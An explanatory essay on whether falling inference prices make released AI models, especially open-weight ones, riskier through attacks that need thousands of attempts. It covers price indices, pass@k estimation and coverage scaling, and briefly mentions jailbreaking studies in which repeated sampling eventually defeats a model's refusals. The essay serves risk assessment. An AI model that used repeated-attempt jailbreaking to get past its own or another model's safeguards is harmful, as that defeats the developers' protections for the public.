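# Falling AI Prices and the Cost of Attacks That Need Thousands of Attempts

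## The argument that cheap attempts make released models more dangerous

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce different output each time someone runs it. It may fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next purely by chance, so someone who wants the result badly enough can keep running the model until it succeeds. If the task is harmful, the danger therefore depends partly on the price of each run.

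If a model succeeds at some harmful task once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $20,000 on average. At $1 an attempt, a success costs $1,000, and at 5 cents it costs $50. The cost of a success falls even though the model gets no better at the task.

The sum behind these figures is one division:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the average cost per success includes the 999 failures. A particular attacker may succeed on the third try or still be paying after 3,000. Researchers write *k* for the number of attempts at the same task, and a large-*k* attack relies on hundreds or thousands of attempts, only one of which has to work.

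### What an attempt is and what it costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and companies that sell access to a model charge by the token. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. Training comes earlier and costs far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker who uses somebody else's model pays only for inference.

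A released model is one that people outside the company that developed it can use. Some companies keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the billions of numbers that the model acquired in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on any hardware that is large enough. The press often calls these models "open source", but most of the releases leave out the training code and data. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control every dealing you have with it.

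A single question and answer uses few tokens. Long tasks usually need an agent, which is a model with tools attached, such as a command line or a web browser. In each round, the model writes an instruction, a tool carries it out, and the software around the model adds the result to a running record. The model retains nothing between rounds, so the software sends it the whole record each time. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 rounds the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or 2.55 million. Doubling the number of rounds would roughly quadruple that total.

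Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running agents built on eight models on 500 real software-repair problems, four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model needs for a one-step reasoning problem about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the cost came from input, the text the model read. Providers charge most for the tokens a model writes, less for new text it reads, and least for text it rereads soon afterward. The researchers broke down the spending of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that rereading was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price.

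The cost of an attempt has to be an average because Bai and colleagues found that token use varies widely between runs. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem, though the most expensive of the four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. Failures also cost more than successes. On the problems that every model failed, GPT-5 used somewhat under half a million more tokens than on the problems that every model solved, and the open-weight model Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognize a hopeless task and stop. Nearly every attempt in a large-k attack fails, so the estimated cost should use the price of a failure. An estimate based on successful runs would be too low.

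An attempt is one complete run from a fresh start to success, failure or a spending limit, including all its rounds. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts attempts the same way in its tests of models repairing software. One attempt cost 0.72 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 13 cents with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17 cents with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures don't represent the price of an attack, because the models are long out of date and each repair touched a single file, but they do show that 5 cents is an ordinary price for a whole run. Security researchers have begun to include cost in their measurements. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, examines how much capability a model provides per dollar.

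### The argument in five premises

The worry about cheap attempts is an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

1. The price of an attempt falls after a model's release.
2. More attempts raise the chance that one of them works.
3. The attacker can cheaply tell which one worked.
4. The attacker can get the attempts without being stopped.
5. Money was what held the attacker back.

Therefore a model that is safe at the budgets attackers have today may become unsafe later, without any change to the model.

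The price of using a released model can fall while its weights stay the same, because the price depends on the chips, the software that runs the model on them, and competition among the firms that sell access.

If the number of attempts is unlimited, more attempts help almost by definition. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will eventually write the right one. Coverage, their term for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves (also called pass@k), would then be perfect. But attackers have budgets, so the argument depends on how fast the chance of success rises over the number of attempts they can pay for.

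The argument also depends on the attacker being able to start afresh each time. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish settings where this is possible from those where it is not. A program on the attacker's own computer is the same at the thousandth attempt as at the first, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, so each failure affects the next attempt. For settings like the login page, they set the number of attempts to one.

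One working result among 1,000 is of little use to an attacker who cannot identify it, so the attacker also needs a checker, which could be a program, an experiment or an expert. The division at the start left out the cost of checking. If an expert charged $50 to look at each result, 1,000 attempts at 5 cents would cost $50 for tokens and $50,000 for the expert. This is why the premise needs the word "cheaply". Brown and colleagues make the same distinction, using "coverage" for whether a correct answer is among the attempts and "precision" for whether anyone can identify it.

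To make thousands of attempts, an attacker needs somewhere to run the model and nobody to step in. A company that sells access can watch what its customers do, limit how much they use and close their accounts. An attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without such a company in between. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), developers who publish weights lose the ability to observe how people use them. The attacker still has to find the hardware, which is a serious requirement for the largest open-weight models.

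A fall in the price of an attack from $20,000 to $50 helps only people who want the result and have the skill and other means to use it, but could not already spend $20,000. How many such people there are depends on which attackers one considers, since an attacker's budget includes hardware, time and skill as well as money. The price cut affects each of the four groups into which Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model differently: ordinary users who run it as it comes, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of a model developer.

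In Wei and colleagues' account, attackers are willing to pay for large amounts of computing because they hope to profit. An attacker who expects to earn millions may find even expensive attempts worth buying, so high prices would not stop that attacker.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same attacker and the same task. Cheap attempts do not produce a usable result if nobody can check which ones succeeded. Even when a task is easy to check, lower prices do not make it more exposed to an attacker who could already afford the attempts. One model can therefore be open to a large-k attack on one task and not on another.

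Roughly speaking, a safety test can establish only that a model is safe at the budgets attackers have today. Wei and colleagues reviewed earlier cybersecurity tests of models and found that those allowing repeated attempts allowed between 3 and 30. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has about a 97% chance of failing all 30, in which case the testers would record zero successes. That result would be fair for an attacker who can afford 30 attempts, but a poor guide to the risk from one who can afford 20,000.

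### Why the developer has to think about later years

A company that runs its own model can respond to cheap attempts by tightening its safeguards, rationing use or retiring the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to copies people already hold, and it cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and that this hinders casual misusers. Takedowns do not affect copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with two open-weight models in August 2025, warns that determined attackers could turn the models to harm and that OpenAI could not then add further protections or revoke access.

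Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, call such releases one-directional. A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. So a developer who publishes a model lets people run it in any later year, at whatever it costs to run by then.

Suppose a developer tests a model when each attempt costs $20 and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attacker with $1,000 can buy 50 attempts and expect 0.05 successes. If the price later falls to 5 cents, the same $1,000 buys 20,000 attempts, and the attacker can expect 20 successes. The original test results would still be correct, but the developer tested for an attacker who could buy only 50 attempts.

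Tse and colleagues write in general terms that a change in the environment in which people use a model can alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same, and they recommend that developers set a lower threshold for a dangerous capability when they plan to publish the weights. But the changes they list as reasons to test again are in training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and form of release, all of which the developer decides. A fall in the price of running the model comes from outside the developer and would not lead to a new test under that list.

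Released models include strong ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent tests. If a closed model can barely do a task now, an open-weight model may barely be able to do it next year, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

### Two test cases

The argument fits some harmful tasks better than others, and software exploits and chemical or biological synthesis plans differ enough to test it. A software exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner never allowed. A synthesis plan is a set of written instructions for making a dangerous substance or organism. Bengio and colleagues treat cyberattacks as a separate risk from biological and chemical misuse, with separate evidence for each.

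An attacker can run an exploit on a private copy of the target, restore the copy and try the next one, and a program can check whether each attempt worked. Wei and colleagues observe that success is usually obvious, because the attacker either has the access or the hidden information or does not. Attacks can also make money. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, moves more than a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers.

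At 5 cents an attempt, a model could write 1,000 synthesis plans for $50, and perhaps one of them would be right. The attacker would need an expert or a laboratory to find out which one, which would cost extra.

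## What it means for the price of AI to fall

In November 2022, using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024 it cost 7 cents, a more than 280-fold drop, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The two prices are for different models. A 2025 table from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists the $20 price for GPT-3.5 itself and the 7-cent price for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small model that Google released almost two years later.

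The argument about cheap attempts starts from the premise that the price of an attempt falls after a model's release. "Price" could mean three things. The list price is what a company charges for a million tokens from a particular model. The price of a capability is what a million tokens cost from whichever models reach a given standard. The price of a task is the number of tokens a model uses on it, multiplied by the price per token. An attacker pays the price of a task once per attempt.

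### List prices of existing models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures list prices using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly collected from archived web pages. Its matched-model index compares each listing with the same listing a month earlier and averages the changes. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). At that rate, an attempt that costs $20 now would still cost about $16 in three years.

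Companies sometimes make large cuts to the price of an existing model. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80%, and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the savings came from making the models more efficient to run. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* gives Luna's new prices as 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of Sol, the most capable model in the family, stayed the same. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-3 went from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022, and the open-weight Llama 2-7B went from 20 cents to 13 cents between December 2023 and April 2024.

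Such cuts are unusual, though. Zhu compared the prices of 203 models in July and August 2026, before and after OpenAI's announcement, and found that 72% had not changed.

The matched-model index could understate the fall in prices for open-weight models, which any company may host. It tracks each provider's listing separately, so a new host offering an old model at half price would count as a new listing and leave the index unchanged. Zhu also uses only posted prices, which exclude discounts for bulk or repeated use.

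### The price of a given capability

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, has fallen. For six benchmarks, it chose scores that models had reached, recorded later models that matched them for less, and fitted a line through each series of prices. GPT-4, for example, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores it chose, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

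The 900-fold figure is weaker than it looks because it is extrapolated from only four models in the table, spread over seven months of 2024. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and extending the fitted line to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold. Epoch AI itself cautioned that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last.

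Zhu measured the price of capability across the whole market, using what economists call a hedonic index, a method they have long applied to computers. Zhu first combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number, θ, for each model, and then fitted this equation to the posted prices in successive 13-month stretches:

log price = α + βθ + δₜ

Here α is a constant, β is how much more the market charges for extra capability, and δₜ is the price level in month *t* with capability held constant. The change in δ between two months is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability.

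From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year because the mix of models changed. Their rising capability was worth 0.58 a year on the same scale. Adjusted for capability, the log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall in price of about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The whole decline came from buyers getting better models for roughly the same money.

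The decline also came in steps, with half of it occurring in two months, February and September 2025. Prices on existing listings hardly changed in those months, but strong, cheap models came out, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September.

### The price of a finished task

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs many more of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by its lowest posted prices, which they collected for April 2024 to November 2025. They focused on best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, they estimated that the cost of a run with a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

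The evidence is thinnest for software repair, where it would be most useful for judging attacks on software. The data include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. The estimated rate of price decline for software repair was similar but much less certain.

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, made a similar calculation for Epoch AI with newer data. They found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. For each date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach the score with any model. The five benchmarks, listed in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, were a mock mathematics competition, the easier levels of FrontierMath (a harder mathematics test), GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and "mystery game" puzzles.

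Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents, which Pplware reports as a 725-fold drop. The 75% score is adjusted for lucky guesses and corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. Roodman and Bye also apply the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but the figures before 2023 are extrapolations, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

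By some estimates, prices for coding fall even faster. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis of two benchmarks, put the halving time at about two months, which would be a 64-fold drop in a year. One of those benchmarks has only 19 tasks.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a task but could not establish that it had fallen, because every interval included both a rise and a fall. This is weak evidence against Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options.

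The last column of the table applies each rate to the earlier example, in which the price of an attempt falls 400-fold, from $20 to 5 cents.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | Years from $20 to 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same model | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 7% | 86 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Tokens at a given capability, whole market | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 40% (1.7-fold) | 12 |
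| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | Nov 2021 to Feb 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, best-value models | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 2.3 |

None of these rates is a forecast, as Zhu says explicitly of a rate fitted to 18 uneven months. But the values in the last column differ so much that the first premise could matter within a few years or hardly at all, depending on which price is used.

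### Why the rates are so far apart

Part of the gap arises because some studies track the cheapest models and others track the whole market. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the estimated rate of price decline dropped by almost half. An attacker can switch models freely, so the price of the cheapest suitable model is the better measure of an attacker's costs.

Even so, this explains only some of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell 37% a year for a level that half the models on sale in January 2025 exceeded, and 57% a year for a level that only the top quarter exceeded. The faster decline is about 2.3-fold a year, still far from 13-fold.

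Token counts probably explain some of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million to reach the same score in December. The total cost fell only about 3-fold because GPT-5.2 was more expensive per token, so a comparison of per-token prices alone would have suggested that the cost had risen.

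Token counts can also push the cost up. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they may cost more per question than older models even if their price per token is lower. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimated rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which ignored token counts. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a standard set of tests, against $3.14 for Fable 5. The price of storing text for reuse was 75% lower with Fable 5.1, but its reasoning and answers cost more.

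Prices also fall much faster for new capabilities than for older ones. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter when a model had only just reached it and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and a little under 5-fold a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the researchers' suggestion that the first company to offer a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. They did not test this explanation. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. An average rate therefore depends on how many new capabilities it includes. The studies also cover different years, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that prices fell unusually fast in the market's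 first years.

Some of the measured fall in price may not be real. If benchmark questions leak into a small model's training data, it can match a larger model's score without matching its ability, and the study will record a price drop for a capability the small model doesn't have. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six behaved differently for newer models than for older ones. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

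Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the annual price fall from 0.51 to 0.34 in logs, or from 40% to 29%. The interval for the slower rate includes zero. Under Zhu's two other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, dropping the six reduced the rate from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38. The rate can change even when the ranking barely does because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

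Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the same risk. Developers have no published benchmark of an attacker's particular target to train on, so the cost of attacks could be falling more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

### Rising costs at the frontier

While old capabilities get cheaper, the newest ones get more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement in scores coincided with higher spending on inference. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

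The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the cost of longer outputs will hold back AI progress. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the longer output every time. Ord estimates that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

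In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that new abilities are expensive at first. But Ord's cost comparison used models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't show how the price of those abilities changed afterward. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Ord read the 10,000-fold figure off a published chart with few data points and no numbers on one axis, and better training methods may already have improved the ratio.

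The reply cites Epoch AI's 2025 study as evidence, but according to a footnote, the study is not ideal support because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually exposed to leaked benchmark questions.

Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different prices. Ord looks at the cost of the hardest task models can do each year, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of one task over several years. Both trends can hold at once, and both appear in the data from Gundlach and colleagues.

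Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, adds that costs per task have risen because models now take on longer tasks. For tasks that a leading model completes half the time, Redwood estimates that the model costs about 3% as much as a person, and says this share has not increased. So if an attack needs thousands of attempts at a task that a model can barely do, each attempt will probably be expensive in the year the task becomes possible and get cheaper soon after.

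### Signs of a slowdown in 2026

Zhu's hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026. Its monthly changes sum to +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. At its average rate for the full 18 months, the index would have fallen by about 0.30. That lies outside the interval, so the slowdown is probably more than noise. It may still be temporary, because seven months is a short time for a series that moves mainly when cheap new models arrive.

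An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year through August 2026. Zhu stopped using that as the headline figure because the August prices came from a different source, which accounted for most of that month's apparent drop.

List prices since then don't suggest that competition has ended. PYMNTS reported in August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. Anthropic later priced Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Anthropic claimed that the model performs like Fable 5.1 on much of the work. *Commodifying thinking*, an essay on the economics of language models, gives Claude Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. If Anthropic's claim is right, output of similar quality now costs 60% less, and the saving again comes from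 a different model. OpenAI similarly says that its Luna model outperforms the older Claude Opus 4.8 on one index of coding tasks at about a quarter of the estimated cost.

Hardware may do more to slow the fall in prices. Equipment and buildings account for most of the cost of a data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The higher share doesn't prove that chips have become more expensive, since designers may be putting more memory on each one. But a chip has to hold the model's weights and the running record of every task in progress, so a shortage of memory limits how many copies of a model can run at once. Epoch AI estimated from memory supply that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33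 million to 171 million agents built on leading models, or billions built on efficient open-weight models.

Supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand has grown faster. Tom's Hardware reported in September that token use had risen more than 25-fold in a year, and Epoch AI still described chips as scarce in November 2026. Sellers who can't meet demand have little reason to lower the price of a model that customers already buy. Despite the chip shortage, developers can still train smaller models that do the same work on less hardware, and the hedonic index suggests that most of the fall in price has come from new models.

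### What this does to the first premise

For one hosted model at list price, the first premise is barely true. An attacker who stays with the same model gets about 7% more attempts for the same money each year, while one who switches to a newer model whenever it does the job for less may get several times as many. The premise holds better if it refers to the price of an attempt with a given chance of success, which falls mostly because cheaper models replace older ones.

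The amendment weakens the conclusion that a model can become unsafe without changing. If hosted prices stay nearly flat, most of the added danger comes from later models, which their developers can test before release. A developer whose hosted model passed its tests at $20 an attempt has less reason to worry that the same model will soon cost 5 cents. Society is no safer, because an attacker doesn't care which company's model succeeds. The cheap replacement is also often open-weight. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up much of the low-cost and mid-cost range of best-value models in November 2025.

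The replacement may also work better or worse for an attacker than the model it replaces. The studies match models by benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores may differ greatly on a task that one of them completes only once in 1,000 attempts. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a new model costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds once in 20,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, each success would cost twice as much. The new model could just as well be better at the task, and the cost per success would then fall faster than any price series indicates.

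The original premise is most plausible for open-weight models on private hardware, where no company sets a list price. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the price trend for open-weight models for falling hardware prices and found a remaining decline of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Much of that decline may come from better new models, which don't reduce the cost of running an old one. The rest comes from better software for running models, some of which works on weights downloaded years ago. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the text and the large model only checks it.

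None of these studies measures how fast the running cost of one fixed open-weight model falls. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna suggests that a model can be made much cheaper to run, if the cut reflects lower costs and not a thinner profit margin.

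## How the chance of success grows with more attempts

A price cut buys an attacker more attempts, and what they are worth depends on how fast the chance of success rises with their number. In the simplest case there is one target, and the model has the same chance of success, *p*, each time it starts afresh. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. So

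chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, *p* is 0.1%. A hundred attempts then give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63%, and about 3,000 give 95%. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first and then flattens. The second thousand attempts add 23 percentage points, and the third thousand add 9.

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs 5 cents, a success costs $50 on average, but an attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to budget about $150. The budget is about three times the average cost whenever *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, because a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ *p* attempts. If the model succeeded only once in a million attempts, the attacker would need about 3 million attempts and $150,000.

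### Estimating the chance from a test

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python programs. They made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. If *n* attempts at a problem include *c* successes, their estimate is

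pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* failures. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of *k* attempts that contain no success. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, for example, 56 of the 120 possible batches of three contain only failures, so pass@3 is 53%. Averaging over all the problems gives the coverage for the whole benchmark.

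The shortcut of putting the measured success rate, *c* ÷ *n*, in place of *p* in the simple formula gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues show. Suppose the true rate is 1% and testers make 100 attempts to estimate pass@100, which is really 63%. More than a third of such tests produce no successes, so the shortcut gives an estimate of zero. Tests with two or more successes give estimates above 63%, but not by enough to compensate, and the average estimate is about 47%. The shortcut would therefore make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The batch method averages exactly 63%, because any *k* of the *n* attempts are as fair a sample as any other *k*.

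But the batch method can't estimate pass@k when *k* is larger than the number of attempts in the test, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. For example, 30 attempts give no direct estimate of pass@1,000. If all 30 fail, the true success rate could still be anything from zero to almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

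### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty, and Chen and colleagues give three examples that Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. When tasks differ this much, the average success rate is a poor guide to how much extra attempts will help.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each task in half of a test and no chance on the other half, for an average of 0.5%. With 10 attempts at each task, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) is 4.8%. If every task had a success rate of 0.5%, coverage would be 4.9%, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect. At 1,000 attempts, coverage is 99% in the second case but 50% in the first, where it can't rise further because the model has no chance on half the tasks.

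An attacker with one particular target therefore can't rely on the average. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded if the target is vulnerable, and otherwise never will. After 100 failures in a row, the chance that the target is vulnerable drops from 50% to 27%, and after 500 it is below 1%. An attacker who doesn't care which target they breach can move on to the next one, so coverage is the right measure of the threat in that case.

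Real tasks split in a similar way. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, failed every run on 65 tasks, succeeded in every run on 14, and had mixed results on 44. Some of the 65 may be impossible for the agent, and others may only need more attempts than the researchers made.

### The coverage curves

Brown and colleagues produced the coverage curves that later theory tries to explain. They made 10,000 attempts per problem with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on school mathematics, competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), formal proofs and competitive programming. They also ran smaller models on MATH and the programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, they made 250 attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

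Coverage rose in almost every case, but far less than it would have if all the problems were equally hard. The last column of the table shows the coverage expected under that assumption, calculated by applying the simple formula to the average one-attempt success rate.

| Model and task | Coverage, one attempt | Attempts | Coverage, all attempts | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
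| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | About 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | Almost 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repair | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | Almost 100% |

In one case more attempts didn't help. Eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

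Where coverage did rise, it often grew by similar amounts each time the number of attempts increased tenfold. A hypothetical set of 100 tasks shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's success rate per attempt is 10% on the first 20 tasks, 1% on the next 20, and 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% on the remaining groups of 20. Ten attempts at each task would solve about 15 tasks, 100 attempts about 35, 1,000 about 55 and 10,000 about 75. Each tenfold increase adds about 20 tasks because it brings the next group within reach. The chance of solving any single task rises much more abruptly. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, it goes from under 10% with 100 attempts to near certainty with 10,000.

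Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with the equation

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. The fit was good for most combinations, though poor for some, particularly the formal proofs. They also noticed that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. A stronger model in the family would therefore need a roughly constant fraction of the attempts that a weaker one needs for the same coverage.

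### Where the curves come from

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, gives each problem its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). When *k* is large, this leads to

coverage ≈ A × (1 − constant × k⁻ᵝ)

Here *A* is the ceiling on coverage, and a small β means that many problems are very hard. Levi fitted the curves from Brown and colleagues and found a typical β of about 0.35. At that value, an attacker would need about seven times as many attempts to halve the gap between coverage and its ceiling.

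A second model in Levi's paper fits the same curves almost as well. It assumes that all problems are equally hard but that attempts overlap, so each new one adds less than the one before. The *i*-th attempt counts as *i*⁻ᵏᵃᵖᵖᵃ of an independent attempt, where kappa sets how quickly this contribution declines. If kappa is 0.5, 10,000 attempts count as about 200 independent ones. For somebody attacking one target, the simple formula still holds if problems differ in difficulty, but if attempts overlap, the chance of success rises much more slowly than the formula predicts.

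In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) favor the first explanation. They examined each problem separately in the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and in results from an earlier study of jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse). On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the simple formula predicts, because fresh runs with the same prompt are separate random draws from the same model. Averaged over all problems, however, success followed a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by 10 divides the remaining failures by a fixed number.

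Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law when there are enough very hard problems. More exactly, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ at large *k* if the density of problems with success rate *p* is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as *p* approaches zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. Results for one model in the jailbreaking data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, support this explanation. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard prompts, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

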